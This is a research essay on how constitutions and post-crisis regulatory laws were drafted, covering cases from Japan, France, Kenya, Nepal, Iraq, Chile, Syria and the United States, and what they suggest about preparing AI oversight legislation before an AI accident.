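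Tunisia planned to write its constitution in a year but took two, from February 2012 to January 2014. Its assembly published three drafts, met more than 300 representatives of civil society, and held 44 meetings with citizens, who made over 2,500 suggestions. The third draft left out proposals from the public and from secular politicians. After protests, the largest party, Ennahda, accepted a commission in which all sides helped settle the disputed points. The murder of two secular politicians in 2013 then brought the work close to collapse, and four civil society organisations, including the main trade union federation, mediated.

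Aydin-Cakir judges the two constitutions by how many of seven protections for the courts they include, such as limits on who can appoint and remove judges. Tunisia's had all seven and Egypt's had four. The comparison is useful for AI because an oversight body needs similar protection to investigate powerful companies or the government.

The extra 16 months are harder to credit, because much of Tunisia's delay came from opponents who were strong enough to block a text they disliked. Luck also played a part. Egypt's army overthrew the government in July 2013, and Aydin-Cakir thinks this may have made Ennahda fear the same fate.

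Tunisia's success also did not last. Good Authority's *Crafting a new constitution doesn't necessarily lead to democracy. Here's what does* (2015), which shares its authors with *When Talk Trumps Text*, said that the country's democracy had "thrived" because of its open process. Tunisia began to turn autocratic after Kais Saied won the presidency in 2019. Aydin-Cakir replies that this does not refute an argument about what the constitution contained in 2014. That is fair, but Tunisia's case shows that good written protections may do little to stop a president who sets out to concentrate power, even after a slow and open drafting process.

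### What longer processes go with

Aydin-Cakir also tested the link between time and judicial protection across the most recent constitutions of 140 countries, all adopted between 1945 and 2018. Constitutions written in a few months had about two of six possible protections, those that took three years had almost three, and those that took six years had four. Each extra year was associated with well under half of one additional protection. If the extra time caused the difference, and if the same were true of laws that set up regulators, passing an AI law in three months instead of nine would weaken the regulator's protections very little on average.

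The sample also leaves out constitutions that countries had already replaced, so it misses failed ones, presumably including some of the worst that were written quickly.

Charlotte Fiedler's analysis for the German Development Institute (DIE, 2019) examines whether peace lasted in 236 periods after armed conflicts within countries between 1946 and 2010. In 62 of them, the country wrote a new constitution. These countries were less likely to return to fighting, and the risk was lower the longer the drafting took. Processes lasting only a couple of months seemed to bring no benefit. Fiedler argues that former enemies learn to trust each other by working out a compromise, which takes time. But enemies who already trust each other a little are also more likely to keep talking for two years, so some of the link between long drafting and peace is probably due to trust that existed beforehand.

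The United Nations Development Programme commissioned a smaller review, of 18 constitution-making processes, for Libya's drafters. Updike Toler summarises it in *Mapping Constitutional Success* (2015), a post on the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*. The review found that the ideal time for making a constitution was between six months and five years, a range wide enough to include both Egypt's eight months and Tunisia's two years. Including the country's elites mattered most, followed by keeping to agreed deadlines. Updike Toler acknowledges that the sample is too small for reliable statistics, that the review used only publications in English, and that other scholars should assess its definition of success.

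The point about deadlines suggests that a short process can work if everyone accepted the timetable beforehand. For example, a legislature could agree before a crisis that any emergency AI law must go through hearings of a fixed length. Whoever is in charge after an accident would then find it harder to claim that there is no time for hearings.

### Speed as a symptom

Quick constitutions can look worse even if speed does no harm. Suppose 200 countries each write a constitution. One leader dominates in half of them, and several groups share power in the rest. A quarter of the constitutions turn out well where one leader dominates, and three quarters where power is shared, however long they take to write. If dominant leaders usually finish quickly and rival groups usually take longer, most quick constitutions will come from countries with a dominant leader, so a smaller share of them will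 turn out well.

| | Turned out well, quick process | Turned out well, slow process |
|---|---|---|
| One leader dominates | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 |
| Power is shared | 15 of 20 | 60 of 80 |
| All countries | 35 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

Forcing a dominant leader to take another year would not change the chance of success, even though slowly drafted constitutions succeed nearly twice as often in the bottom row.

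Aydin-Cakir similarly treats the length of the process as a sign of how evenly power is spread, because weak parties have to give in early and strong ones can hold out. The theory also holds that time itself helps, since a longer process lets the public organise and lets rivals get to know each other. The link with time remains when the regression controls for whether the executive was the main actor. But a yes-or-no measure of executive control misses a case like Egypt, where one faction dominated the assembly that drafted the constitution.

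Ginsburg and colleagues have separate evidence that who controls the drafting affects the text. On a 0-to-1 index of the legislature's formal powers, constitutions written mainly by the executive averaged 0.30, compared with 0.37 for those written by legislatures and 0.38 for those written by specially elected assemblies. Eisenstadt and colleagues add that rulers often appoint drafters in a hurry to head off demands for public input. In those cases haste contributes to a worse constitution, but only because the rulers used it to avoid public input.

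A better test would compare countries with a similar balance of power whose deadlines differed for some outside reason. Fiedler notes that foreign governments and international organisations often press countries to finish their constitutions within months of a war, and differences in that pressure might provide such a test. But Widner (2008), in *Constitution Writing in Post-Conflict Settings*, calls it "devilishly difficult" to show that procedures made the difference, even in celebrated cases such as South Africa.

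For an AI law, the equivalent of a dominant leader would be a party that controls both the legislature and the executive, or a few companies that no one in government can contradict. A law passed quickly under those conditions deserves more suspicion than one passed just as quickly that rival parties and independent experts could have stopped.

### Crisis and lack of preparation

Critics of hasty lawmaking often don't distinguish between speed, crisis and lack of preparation. A law passed three weeks after a disaster may involve all three, but each can occur without the others and would need a different remedy.

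Crises do not always lead to quick drafting. Nepal's civil war ended in 2006 with a peace agreement that promised a new constitution, but the assembly first met in 2008 and the country did not get its constitution until 2015. New constitutions also do not always follow crises. Ginsburg and colleagues estimate that about half came within three years of a crisis, which they define broadly to include wars, coups, economic or domestic crises, and changes of regime or territory. Sweden reformed its 163-year-old constitution in 1972 without any of these.

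Research that Eisenstadt and colleagues cite found that a new constitution followed within a year in only 19% of transitions to democracy and 27% of transitions to authoritarian rule. If AI accidents are similar, most will not produce a new oversight body, whether or not somebody has a draft ready.

A crisis can damage a constitution even when the drafters have plenty of time. Ludsin (2011), in *Peacemaking and Constitution-Drafting*, argues that when people write a constitution to stop a war, the needs of the peace deal tend to override those of the future state. An armed group may win a veto because it will not stop fighting without one, and the veto then remains in the constitution for decades. Ludsin recommends adopting an interim constitution first and writing the permanent one once the country is safer. The counterpart for AI would be a temporary measure, which would also let a legislature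 reject a bad permanent law.

A country with a good draft ready can adopt it quickly, and studies of drafting time can miss the years spent preparing it. Ginsburg and colleagues count from the official announcement of a new constitution if they can find one, and otherwise from a later step such as the election or first meeting of the drafting body. Aydin-Cakir counts from when the drafting body is elected, appointed or first meets. Suppose one country adopts a text that scholars and opposition parties had worked on for ten years, and another adopts a text that a general's lawyers wrote after a coup. If both take two months from the first meeting, both count as two-month constitutions, and any benefit from the ten years of work would make fast drafting look better in the statistics.

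### No count of earlier drafts

None of these statistical studies compares constitutions that began from a draft written before the crisis with constitutions that did not. International IDEA's *Database on Constitution-Building Processes in Fragile Settings* comes closer than most. It expands Widner's dataset to more than 200 variables and covers countries that changed their constitutions during or after armed conflict since 2001. It records whether there was an interim constitution and separately describes each body that worked on the first draft when several did so in turn. But an interim constitution usually comes out of negotiations after a conflict, so its presence does not show whether anyone had prepared a text before the fighting began.

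Recording only whether earlier drafts existed would not be enough anyway, because almost every country has an old constitution to work from. Eisenstadt and colleagues cite earlier research which found that new constitutions match the ones they replace on 81% of topics. Legislators creating the first AI oversight body would have no earlier AI agency to copy, though they could borrow from the laws behind other regulators.

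The datasets also tend to leave out processes that failed. Martin's 300 processes, for example, all ended in a new constitution, though many processes do not. ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building*, a review of 2025, found that Guinea was the only country to complete a new constitution that year, under a military regime, while a draft in The Gambia failed in parliament. Leaving out a slow process that collapses after, say, four years makes slowness look better than it is.

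The statistics therefore cannot directly show whether prepared drafts lead to better institutions. To find out, researchers would need to list crises, including those that produced no new constitution, and look for drafts that existed beforehand. They would then apply the influence tests to each draft and compare countries where power was similarly divided. Even a few dozen cases would require a great deal of archival work.

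## When were constitutions prepared beforehand used, and when were they ignored?

After a crisis, people have tended to use earlier constitutional work when those who held or agreed with it also controlled the next decision. Seven countries fit this pattern fairly well. In Japan, France, Kenya and Nepal, this work shaped the constitution that came into force, while in Iraq, Chile and Syria very little of it did.

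| Case | Prior text | Author | Time from crisis to text | What drafters kept | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan 1946 | Policy paper; private draft | US officials; Japanese scholars | 6 months | Most American aims, some private ideas | In force, never amended |
| France 1958 | Bayeux speech, 1946 | Charles de Gaulle | 4 months | Strong presidency | In force, often amended |
| Kenya 2010 | Drafts of 2004 and 2005 | National conference; government | 2½ years | Rights, local self-government, second chamber | In force |
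| Nepal 2015 | Partial texts and agreements, 2008–15 | Two elected assemblies | 5 months | Federal republic | In force, after deadly protests |
| Iraq 2003–05 | Future of Iraq reports | US State Department and Iraqi exiles | 11 months (interim), 2½ years (permanent) | Broad aims at most | 2005 constitution in force |
| Chile 2019–23 | Draft of 2018; experts' draft of 2023 | President Bachelet's government; 24 experts | Nearly 3 years to the first new draft | Little of the first, much of the second | Voters rejected both new constitutions |
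| Syria 2025 | Talks from 2019, no agreed text | UN-sponsored committee | 3 months | Nothing traceable | Interim, for a five-year transition |

Each period starts with the event that made a new text possible, such as Japan's surrender or the fall of President Assad in Syria. The choice of starting point makes a large difference, since Nepal took five months counting from its earthquake but nine years counting from the end of its civil war.

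### Japan's week of drafting

Japan surrendered in August 1945, and the American occupation under General Douglas MacArthur at first left constitutional reform to the Japanese government. On 1 February 1946, a newspaper attacked the government committee's proposal as too conservative. MacArthur had reason to hurry because an international commission that could limit his authority over the constitution would start work on 26 February. According to *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*, a history by Japan's National Diet Library, MacArthur set out the main points on 3 February and staff at general headquarters (GHQ) began writing the next day. Eight committees secretly drafted 92 articles. On 13 February, the Americans told Japanese ministers that the government's proposal was "wholly unacceptable" and gave them the GHQ draft.

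The staff already had a paper from Washington, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (1946), which listed the reforms the United States wanted. Officials had circulated a first version in November 1945 and approved the final one on 7 January 1946. The National Diet Library's *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System (SWNCC 228)* (2003) explains that Washington sent it to MacArthur for information rather than as an order, but that the drafters checked their work against it as a "control document".

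Most of the list is in the constitution. The cabinet answers to the Diet, Japan's parliament, and must resign or face an election if it loses a vote of confidence. The emperor acts only on the cabinet's advice, and the Diet controls the imperial household's spending. Voters elect the heads of local government. The bill that reached the Diet lacked one American safeguard, that all ministers be civilians, and the upper house added it. The most famous article, which renounces war, came from MacArthur's notes. The Washington paper had assumed that the Allies would abolish Japan's armed forces.

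GHQ also had a draft by a private group of Japanese scholars and writers, the Constitution Investigation Association. The group published it on 26 December 1945, and a member took it to headquarters, according to the National Diet Library's *Constitution Investigation Association, "Outline of Constitution Draft"* (2003). The draft based sovereignty on the people and limited the emperor to ceremonial duties. American translators had a version ready within five days. On 11 January, Lieutenant Colonel Milo Rowell reviewed it section by section in GHQ's *Comments on Constitutional Revision proposed by Private Group* (1946). He called it "democratic and acceptable" but wanted to add protection against unreasonable searches, a right to a lawyer, speedy public trials, courts that could strike down laws, and a popular vote on amendments, all of which are in the final constitution.

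The National Diet Library's *Rowell "Comments on Constitutional revision proposed by private group"* (2003) concludes that the association's draft greatly influenced the American draft. Rowell's memo is strong evidence that the right people read the association's draft in time. The ideas the two drafts share are weaker evidence of influence, because Washington already wanted an elected government and guaranteed rights, and American lawyers would have included them anyway. Political parties, lawyers and other individuals also wrote drafts that winter, so GHQ would have had other Japanese texts to draw on.

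Some of the association's ideas entered the constitution through the Diet instead. The association's draft promised compensation to people acquitted of crimes. Rowell strongly recommended deleting this, fearing that police would force confessions to save the state money, but the Diet later added a similar right. The Diet also added a right to a decent minimum standard of living. Tatsuo Morito, who had worked on the association's draft, argued for that clause as a Socialist member of the Diet. An author who later gets a seat in the legislature can revive a proposal that the first official reader ignored.

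Japan is weaker evidence for preparing before a crisis than it looks, because the American paper and the private draft were both written after the surrender, though before the week of drafting. American officials had been thinking about post-war Japan during the war, but the case most clearly shows that a few months of work can be very useful when a deadline suddenly appears.

Washington also warned in its paper that the Japanese would be less likely to support reforms they knew the Allies had imposed. GHQ imposed them anyway, and Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the constitution has lasted 80 years without an amendment. It has gone unamended partly because any change needs two-thirds of both houses and a referendum. The private group had wanted Japan to write a new constitution within ten years.

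### De Gaulle's design and de Gaulle's power

The gap between design and use was much longer in the French case. Charles de Gaulle, who had led the Free French during the war, resigned as head of the government in January 1946 because the main parties wanted an all-powerful assembly. In a speech at Bayeux that June, he described a system with a president above the parties, chosen by a broad electoral college instead of by parliament. The president would appoint the prime minister, chair cabinet meetings, and call elections in moments of grave confusion.

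French voters adopted a different constitution that October. De Gaulle founded a party to oppose it, but the party had lost much of its support by 1953, and he said almost nothing about the constitution for the next few years. In May 1958, supporters of French rule in Algeria rose up in Algiers with army backing. Under threat of a military landing in Paris, parliament made de Gaulle prime minister on 1 June and two days later authorised his government to write a new constitution.

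Michel Debré, de Gaulle's justice minister and loyal follower, led a small group of young government lawyers in drafting the constitution (Blachèr and Garrigues, 2022). They began on 12 June and finished the technical work by mid-July. De Gaulle presented the text to the public on 4 September, and 82.6% of voters approved it on 28 September. The previous constitution had taken twelve months to write.

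The presidency in the 1958 constitution closely follows de Gaulle's Bayeux speech, which he had given twelve years earlier and which everyone involved knew. The speech also proposed that representatives of economic, family and intellectual organisations sit in the second chamber alongside members chosen by local councils, but the 1958 Senate had no such representatives. When de Gaulle asked voters for something similar in 1969, they refused and he resigned.

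Much of France's 1958 constitution came from earlier work. The legal scholar Benjamin Fargeaud, in a thesis excerpted by the Université d'Orléans (2024), traces the rules on confidence votes largely to reform bills that parliament had considered under the old constitution. Lawyers from the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, supplied much of the new division between what parliament may legislate and what the government may decide by decree. University professors of constitutional law had spent a decade arguing against tight rules on parliament. Their advice counted for little, though they knew the subject as well as anyone, while the former prime ministers who had brought the reform bills now sat in de Gaulle's cabinet and defended the rules on confidence votes there.

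It is hard to say how much the speech itself mattered, because de Gaulle was in charge when the time came. If he had not given it in 1946, his instructions in 1958 would probably have been much the same. The speech did save some time, because Debré already knew what de Gaulle wanted and could work without constant supervision. It could not settle everything, because parliament had set five conditions for the new constitution, including that the government must still answer to parliament. Elster's assemblies often ignored instructions of this kind, but de Gaulle's government followed them. His government included leaders of the old parties and needed voters to approve the constitution.

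Publishing a design early also lets critics predict its consequences. Five days after the Bayeux speech, the Socialist Léon Blum argued that a president that powerful would logically have to be elected directly by the people, which in France had a history of ending in one-man rule. The 1958 constitution kept the electoral college, but de Gaulle replaced it with direct election in 1962.

### Kenya's second attempt

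In Kenya the prepared texts came from a process that had failed. In March 2004 a national conference adopted a draft with an essentially parliamentary system, a second chamber, and strong regional and local government. President Mwai Kibaki's government disliked the draft and rewrote it in parliament, restoring a very powerful presidency and removing the second chamber. Voters rejected the rewritten version in 2005, with 57% against (Zulueta-Fülscher 2023, *How Constitution-Making Fails and What We Can Learn from It*). The campaign against it produced a new opposition movement led by Raila Odinga.

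Kibaki and Odinga then fought a disputed presidential election in December 2007. More than a thousand people died in the violence that followed. Under the deal that ended it, Kibaki remained president, Odinga became prime minister, and both sides promised a new constitution. Parliament gave the work to a committee of nine experts and required them by law to begin with the existing drafts, identify the points they had in common, and concentrate on what was still in dispute.

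A statute named the earlier drafts as the starting material for Kenya's 2010 constitution, which is very clear evidence that they were used. The constitution kept the drafts' long list of rights, elected local governments and second chamber, but not their parliamentary system. The experts first proposed dividing executive power between a president and a prime minister, and politicians from both sides then chose a presidential system with stronger checks. About two-thirds of voters approved the constitution in August 2010.

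With the drafts, the experts didn't have to reopen every question, but the process still took two and a half years after the violence. The drafts may have been most useful for showing which disagreements were real. Kenyan politicians had already tried to push through a text that favored one side, and it had lost. An AI bill that fails in committee could be similarly useful if it leaves a record of who objected to which clause and why.

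### Nepal after the earthquake

The assembly that Nepal elected in 2008, after a ten-year civil war, could not agree on how to divide the country into provinces. The Maoists, who had fought the war, and the Madhesi, a historically marginalised group from the southern plains, wanted between ten and fourteen provinces based mainly on identity. The older parties wanted at most six, based mainly on whether each could support itself. A Supreme Court ruling ended the assembly in 2012. The interim constitution did not provide for a second one, so the parties had to improvise, and the chief justice led a temporary government until new elections in November 2013.

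The second assembly took over what the first had agreed, but it too missed its deadlines. On 25 April 2015 an earthquake killed nearly 9,000 people. In June the main parties reached a sixteen-point agreement, and a constitution dividing the country into seven provinces took effect on 20 September.

The earthquake in Nepal probably hastened a deal that the 2013 election had made likely. Zulueta-Fülscher observes that the Maoists joined the two older parties behind a final text only after the earthquake. But the election had cut the Maoists to third place and given the two older parties more than half the seats, which left the Maoists less able to hold out. The case also fits the view of Cohen and colleagues that solutions exist before there is an occasion to adopt them, since an earthquake has no bearing on where provincial borders should run.

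Madhesi and Janajati (indigenous) groups strongly opposed the final map. Protests in the plains began before the constitution came into force and continued afterwards, and more than 40 people died. Years of drafting had left only a few questions open, and party leaders could settle those quickly without the people who disagreed. A nearly finished AI law can likewise be risky in a crisis, even if most of it is sensible. If the last open question is who appoints the inspectors, a hurried majority may answer it in its own favour.

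### Iraq's unused reports

The US State Department began the Future of Iraq Project well before the invasion of March 2003. More than 200 Iraqis, many of them exiles, joined working groups on subjects from electricity to the transition to democracy and wrote over a thousand pages of reports. In January 2003, President George W. Bush gave the Defense Department responsibility for post-war Iraq. Its officials made little use of the reports and kept the project's director off their team.

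The project had not produced a constitution ready to adopt. Its groups wrote reports, some with competing recommendations, so most of their work was at the outline stage. Iraq got an interim constitution in March 2004 and a permanent one through a referendum in October 2005.

Some of the project's aims appear in both texts. Its group on democracy favoured a federal Iraq, for example, and Iraq became federal. But the Kurdish parties had wanted federalism since the early 1990s and governed their own region, so Iraq would probably have become federal without the project. Another explanation, from Horowitz's *Constitution-Making*, is that drafters react against whatever they have just escaped. Iraq had been highly centralised under Saddam Hussein, and its drafters created one of the most decentralised federations in the world. A few Iraqis who had taken part in the project later helped write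 the interim constitution, so the project may have had some influence that a comparison of the texts would not show.

Horowitz is generally doubtful about outside advice on constitutions. Foreign experts tend to recommend their own countries' systems. A Norwegian consultant in the Balkans, for example, favored Norway's electoral system. Local drafters tend to borrow from countries they already admire.

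### Chile's two rejections

President Michelle Bachelet sent a complete draft constitution to Chile's Congress in March 2018, five days before leaving office. More than 200,000 people had taken part in meetings to discuss what it should contain. The next president, Sebastián Piñera, did not pursue it. When mass protests began in October 2019, Chile already had a complete draft that was less than two years old.

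Chile's parties agreed in November 2019 to let voters decide whether to have a new constitution, which would be written from scratch. The right won less than a third of the seats in the convention elected to draft it, too few to block any proposal. The convention finished its draft in July 2022, and 62% of voters rejected it that September. Zulueta-Fülscher considers the exclusion of conservative parties from the convention's negotiations a critical reason for the defeat.

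For the second attempt, Congress appointed 24 experts from across the political spectrum, who agreed on a draft by June 2023. An elected council then revised it, and this time the right had enough seats to pass any change on its own. The council kept much of the experts' text but changed parts that mattered a great deal to voters. It reworded the protection of unborn life in a way opponents feared would threaten legal abortion, and it exempted people's main homes from property tax. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected the revised draft.

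On the influence tests, the experts' draft therefore does well for shared text but less well for the survival of its contested parts.

Chilean voters could also reject a new constitution and keep the existing one, which was written in 1980 under the dictator Augusto Pinochet but had been heavily amended since. The state went on working under it after both votes. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the drafters controlled the proposal, but voters had a tolerable alternative. In Japan, by contrast, the Americans had made clear that they would not accept the old constitution or a lightly revised version of it.

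### Syria's missing draft

The UN Security Council called for a new Syrian constitution in 2015, during the civil war. A committee of 150 people, drawn equally from the government, the opposition and civil society, first met in Geneva in October 2019. A smaller group of 45 held eight rounds of talks, the last in June 2022, but never agreed on a text.

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, on 8 December 2024. As interim president, Sharaa appointed a small drafting committee on 2 March 2025 and signed its constitutional declaration on 13 March. The declaration lets the president appoint a third of the legislature and all the judges of the constitutional court. The Kurdish-led authorities in the north-east, who had no part in writing it, rejected it.

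Sharaa's armed group had never had a seat at the Geneva talks, and the government represented there no longer existed. After more than two years of talks, the committee also had no draft for the new rulers to adopt, even if they had wanted to. Syria is therefore a case of failed preparation rather than of an ignored draft. A published text with its disagreements marked, like the one Kenya's experts inherited, might at least have given critics something to compare the declaration with.

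### Did the holder of the draft have power?

Whether a prepared design was used depended more on its backers' power than on anything else. De Gaulle had a design and became head of the government. MacArthur's staff had Washington's list and could impose it on the Japanese government. Prepared designs were ignored in Chile, where Bachelet was leaving office, in Iraq, where the State Department had lost control of policy, and in Syria, where nobody from the Geneva committee was in charge.

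Power can easily become a circular explanation, because anyone whose draft succeeds must have had enough of it. It is more useful to ask who had to approve the text and whether the draft's holder could win their approval. Kibaki's government had the votes to rewrite Kenya's draft in parliament but lost the referendum. Chile's convention and council each controlled the drafting but also lost their referendums. Sharaa did not need the voters' approval. De Gaulle did, and he won it along with every other approval he needed, helped by old rivals in the cabinet and widespread fear of civil war.

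The Japanese scholars are a partial exception. They had no power, yet a senior officer's staff studied their draft sixteen days after it came out. They had a short text, a translator and an official who wanted to read it. They were also lucky that the occupiers wanted a liberal constitution and the Japanese government had not proposed one. Their case supports Sherman's point that it helps to have the right officials read a proposal early.

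### Had rival parties helped to write it?

Agreement among rivals before a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for prepared work to be used. De Gaulle's rivals had no part in the Bayeux speech, and no Japanese party helped write the American list, but both had a large effect. Syria's committee included the government and its opponents, at least formally, and its work went unused. Chile's experts came from across the political spectrum, and the next body still changed their text.

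A constitution prepared beforehand seems to matter more where several groups can each block the result. Kenya's 2004 draft had come out of a broad conference. After the 2007–08 election violence, neither Kibaki's side nor Odinga's could impose a constitution alone, so it was attractive to start from a draft that both had already argued over. In Nepal, the three largest parties could pass a constitution without the Madhesi but could not make them accept it.

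Rivals do not have to help write the first version of a constitution, provided they have a real chance to change it before the final vote. The old French parties joined the process only in 1958, when their leaders entered the cabinet, and they still got some of their own reform plans into the text. If an AI bill is drafted before a crisis, opponents may have no interest in negotiating over a hypothetical law. Its drafters can sensibly leave clear options on the points opponents are most likely to contest.

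### Did it belong to a discredited order?

A draft constitution can lose support because people associate it with a discredited government. The occupiers rejected the Japanese government's proposal because it stayed close to the old imperial constitution, which they blamed for military rule. Chile's protesters were angry with the whole political class of the previous thirty years, including Bachelet, who had been president for eight of them. Saddam's rule turned Iraq's drafters against centralised government.

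But people often reuse parts of an order they have just condemned. The 1958 French constitution took its rules on confidence votes from the regime it replaced. Those rules suited ministers who had once been prime ministers and had lost office to hostile votes. Syria's new rulers scrapped Assad's constitution and then wrote another with a dominant president, which suited the person in charge. Chile's 1980 constitution has the worst associations of any text in the table, but it is still in force because voters rejected both proposed replacements.

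So a draft's association with the old order probably counts against it mainly when nobody powerful has a use for the draft. After an accident at an AI company, for instance, legislators would have reason to distrust a regulatory scheme the company had promoted. They might still adopt its testing standards if their staff thought the standards were good and had no others ready.

### Seven cases chosen for their outcomes

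This section uses these seven cases because they are well-known examples of drafts that people used or ignored, so the four-to-three split doesn't show how likely a prepared draft is to be used. Ginsburg and Bisarya acknowledge a related problem in *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making*, whose seven cases are all constitutions that countries finished.

The share of cases with substantial uptake changes easily when a few more countries are added. Fiji's government rejected a draft that a commission had written after wide public consultation, rewrote it, and put its own version into force in 2013. In Yemen, Houthi rebels responded to the submission of a draft in January 2015 by taking over the capital, and the country never adopted it. Libya's assembly approved a draft in 2017, but the warring sides ignored it. Including these three cases lowers the share from 57% to 40%. Adding successes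 such as South Africa, which built its final constitution on principles in an interim one, could raise it again.

Successes may also be rarer than the table suggests. Zulueta-Fülscher estimates that about twenty large-scale constitutional reforms are under way in a given year, but counts only eight that produced a new or fundamentally changed constitution between 2018 and 2023. In all eight, one side was in control, so negotiated successes like Kenya's are probably the exception.

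Seven cases are also too few to separate the three explanations, because three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. Several of the answers depend on judgement. France, for example, counts as having rival participation if one looks at the cabinet of 1958, but not if one looks at 1946.

Power may also matter less for an AI oversight body, because politicians are less likely to fight over its details than over who governs the country.

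Comparing two attempts in the same country is probably more informative than comparing Japan with Syria, because the history, language and most of the politicians stay the same. Kenya's voters rejected one constitution in 2005 and approved another in 2010, although both drew on the conference draft of 2004. Between the two votes, more than a thousand people died, the main rivals began to govern together, and the drafters restored the second chamber and strengthened local government. Any of these might have changed the result.

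## Did prepared plans shape the agencies and treaties created after disasters?

Plans made before a disaster have shaped several regulators and treaties, but seldom as their drafters expected. Officials often kept the idea and rewrote the text. In two American cases, the most important provision took shape only after the disaster. Each case in this section concerns a single industry or danger, so it is a closer comparison to AI oversight than a constitution is.

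### The drug law of 1938

The United States had regulated medicines since 1906, but companies did not have to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's approval for a new law. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials and government lawyers drafted it with three outside advisers. One of the advisers, Cavers, recalls in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill that June without having read all of it.

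The bill spent five years in Congress. Makers of food, medicines and cosmetics opposed it, and newspapers, which relied partly on those companies' advertising for income, hardly covered it. The Senate passed a version in 1935. The House passed its own in 1936 but wanted the Federal Trade Commission, not the FDA, to police advertising, and it rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed another version in 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

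In September and October 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They had legal grounds to seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implies that it contains alcohol, instead of a "solution".

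The bill before Congress would have given the FDA better grounds for seizure, but Cavers thought the deaths could easily have happened even if one of its earlier versions had been law. None of those versions required companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it. Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill on new drugs before the end of 1937, and the House added a fuller version of it to the main bill. Roosevelt signed the combined bill on 25 June 1938. A company now had to send the government its safety tests for a new drug and could start selling it after 60 days unless officials objected or asked for more time.

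The 1933 draft does well on the influence tests of shared text and order of events. The final law descends from it through a series of published bills, and the draft was written four years before the poisonings. Some contested parts of the draft did not survive: FDA control of advertising, FDA power to add to the list of habit-forming drugs, and a rule that labels give a drug's full formula. Cavers still thought the law was a vast improvement.

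The section on new drugs, which became the most famous part of the law, draws the least on the early drafting. In 1933 the drafters had instructions to keep the FDA in its existing role of catching offenders after a sale. Cavers wrote that a licensing system would have protected people much better if it had been feasible, but that Congress would never have accepted anything so ambitious. When the poisonings made Congress more willing, someone had to write the section from scratch. It was attached to the old bill, but it might have become law without that bill, because the Senate had also passed Copeland's separate one. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, relied on the section to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market.

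Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note how often scholars say that new regulatory laws follow tragedies. In this case Congress would probably have passed a law even without the deaths. Cavers says there was rarely reason to doubt that it would, and that the real fight was over how strong the law would be. That fight continued after the deaths, and in June 1938 the House passed a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 law, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened the clause.

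Cavers's one regret about the drafting was that the group, hurrying to introduce the bill before Congress went home, had asked companies for their opinions without showing them a text. He thought this created a suspicion that never went away. He did not regret starting with a strict bill, since companies gradually got used to clauses that had horrified them at first. This is a decent argument for publishing a strict AI bill years before anyone expects it to pass.

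### The bank rescue of 2008

Treasury officials wrote an emergency plan for American banks in the spring of 2008. They called it "Break the Glass", after the instruction on a fire alarm, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. Swagel (2009), who wrote the memo with Neel Kashkari, lists its four options in *The Financial Crisis*: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. Swagel and Kashkari had a $500 billion fund in mind.

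Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked at the Treasury at the time, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that Paulson preferred to buy the assets, partly because he disliked anything that looked like nationalisation. The Treasury did not ask Congress for the money that spring because it expected a refusal and feared that a failed request would start the panic it wanted to prevent. People drafting an AI law face less risk in proposing it early, because publishing a licensing bill would not cause an accident.

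Sherman writes that the rescue law rested largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. He seems to combine two documents. The memo, written in the spring, listed options and was not a bill. The three-page text was the Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008), which went to Congress on 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Swagel's timeline places the drafting of the legislation after the collapse of Lehman and the insurer AIG. Swagel also dates the first phase of the crisis from August 2007, so even the memo was written after the crisis had begun.

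The Treasury's three-page proposal set the core of the law: $700 billion and wide authority to buy mortgage-related assets. It also would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. After an uproar over that clause, Congress added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and government audits. On 29 September the House rejected the amended bill by 228 votes to 205, and the stock market fell almost 9% that day. Four days later the House approved a further revision by 263 to 171. This is roughly what Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts, because members had just seen how the market reacted to the fallback, which was having no law.

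The Treasury then used very little of its plan. The banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and officials learned that they could not hold even small test auctions until about December. Jester and colleagues also calculated that a dollar invested in a bank could support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on bad assets bought only a dollar of them. Between 9 and 13 October, officials wrote the terms for a $250 billion program to buy shares in banks. Paulson cancelled the asset purchases on 12 November.

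The officials disagree about when Paulson changed his mind. Swagel says he did so after the law passed, as markets got worse, and insists that the original request was not a trick. Jester and colleagues say that during the negotiations Paulson had already accepted that the government would probably have to invest in banks, and had told President Bush so. Swagel also says that no House Republican would have voted for an open request to buy bank shares. If so, the plan Paulson favoured was useful mainly because Congress could vote for it.

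The change of plan was legal because the final law let the Treasury buy "any other financial instrument" it considered necessary for financial stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve. The Treasury later used the same clause to rescue carmakers, after a separate bill for them had failed in the Senate. A broad emergency clause in an AI law would likewise let officials correct a bad plan quickly, but it would also let them do things that legislators had refused to approve.

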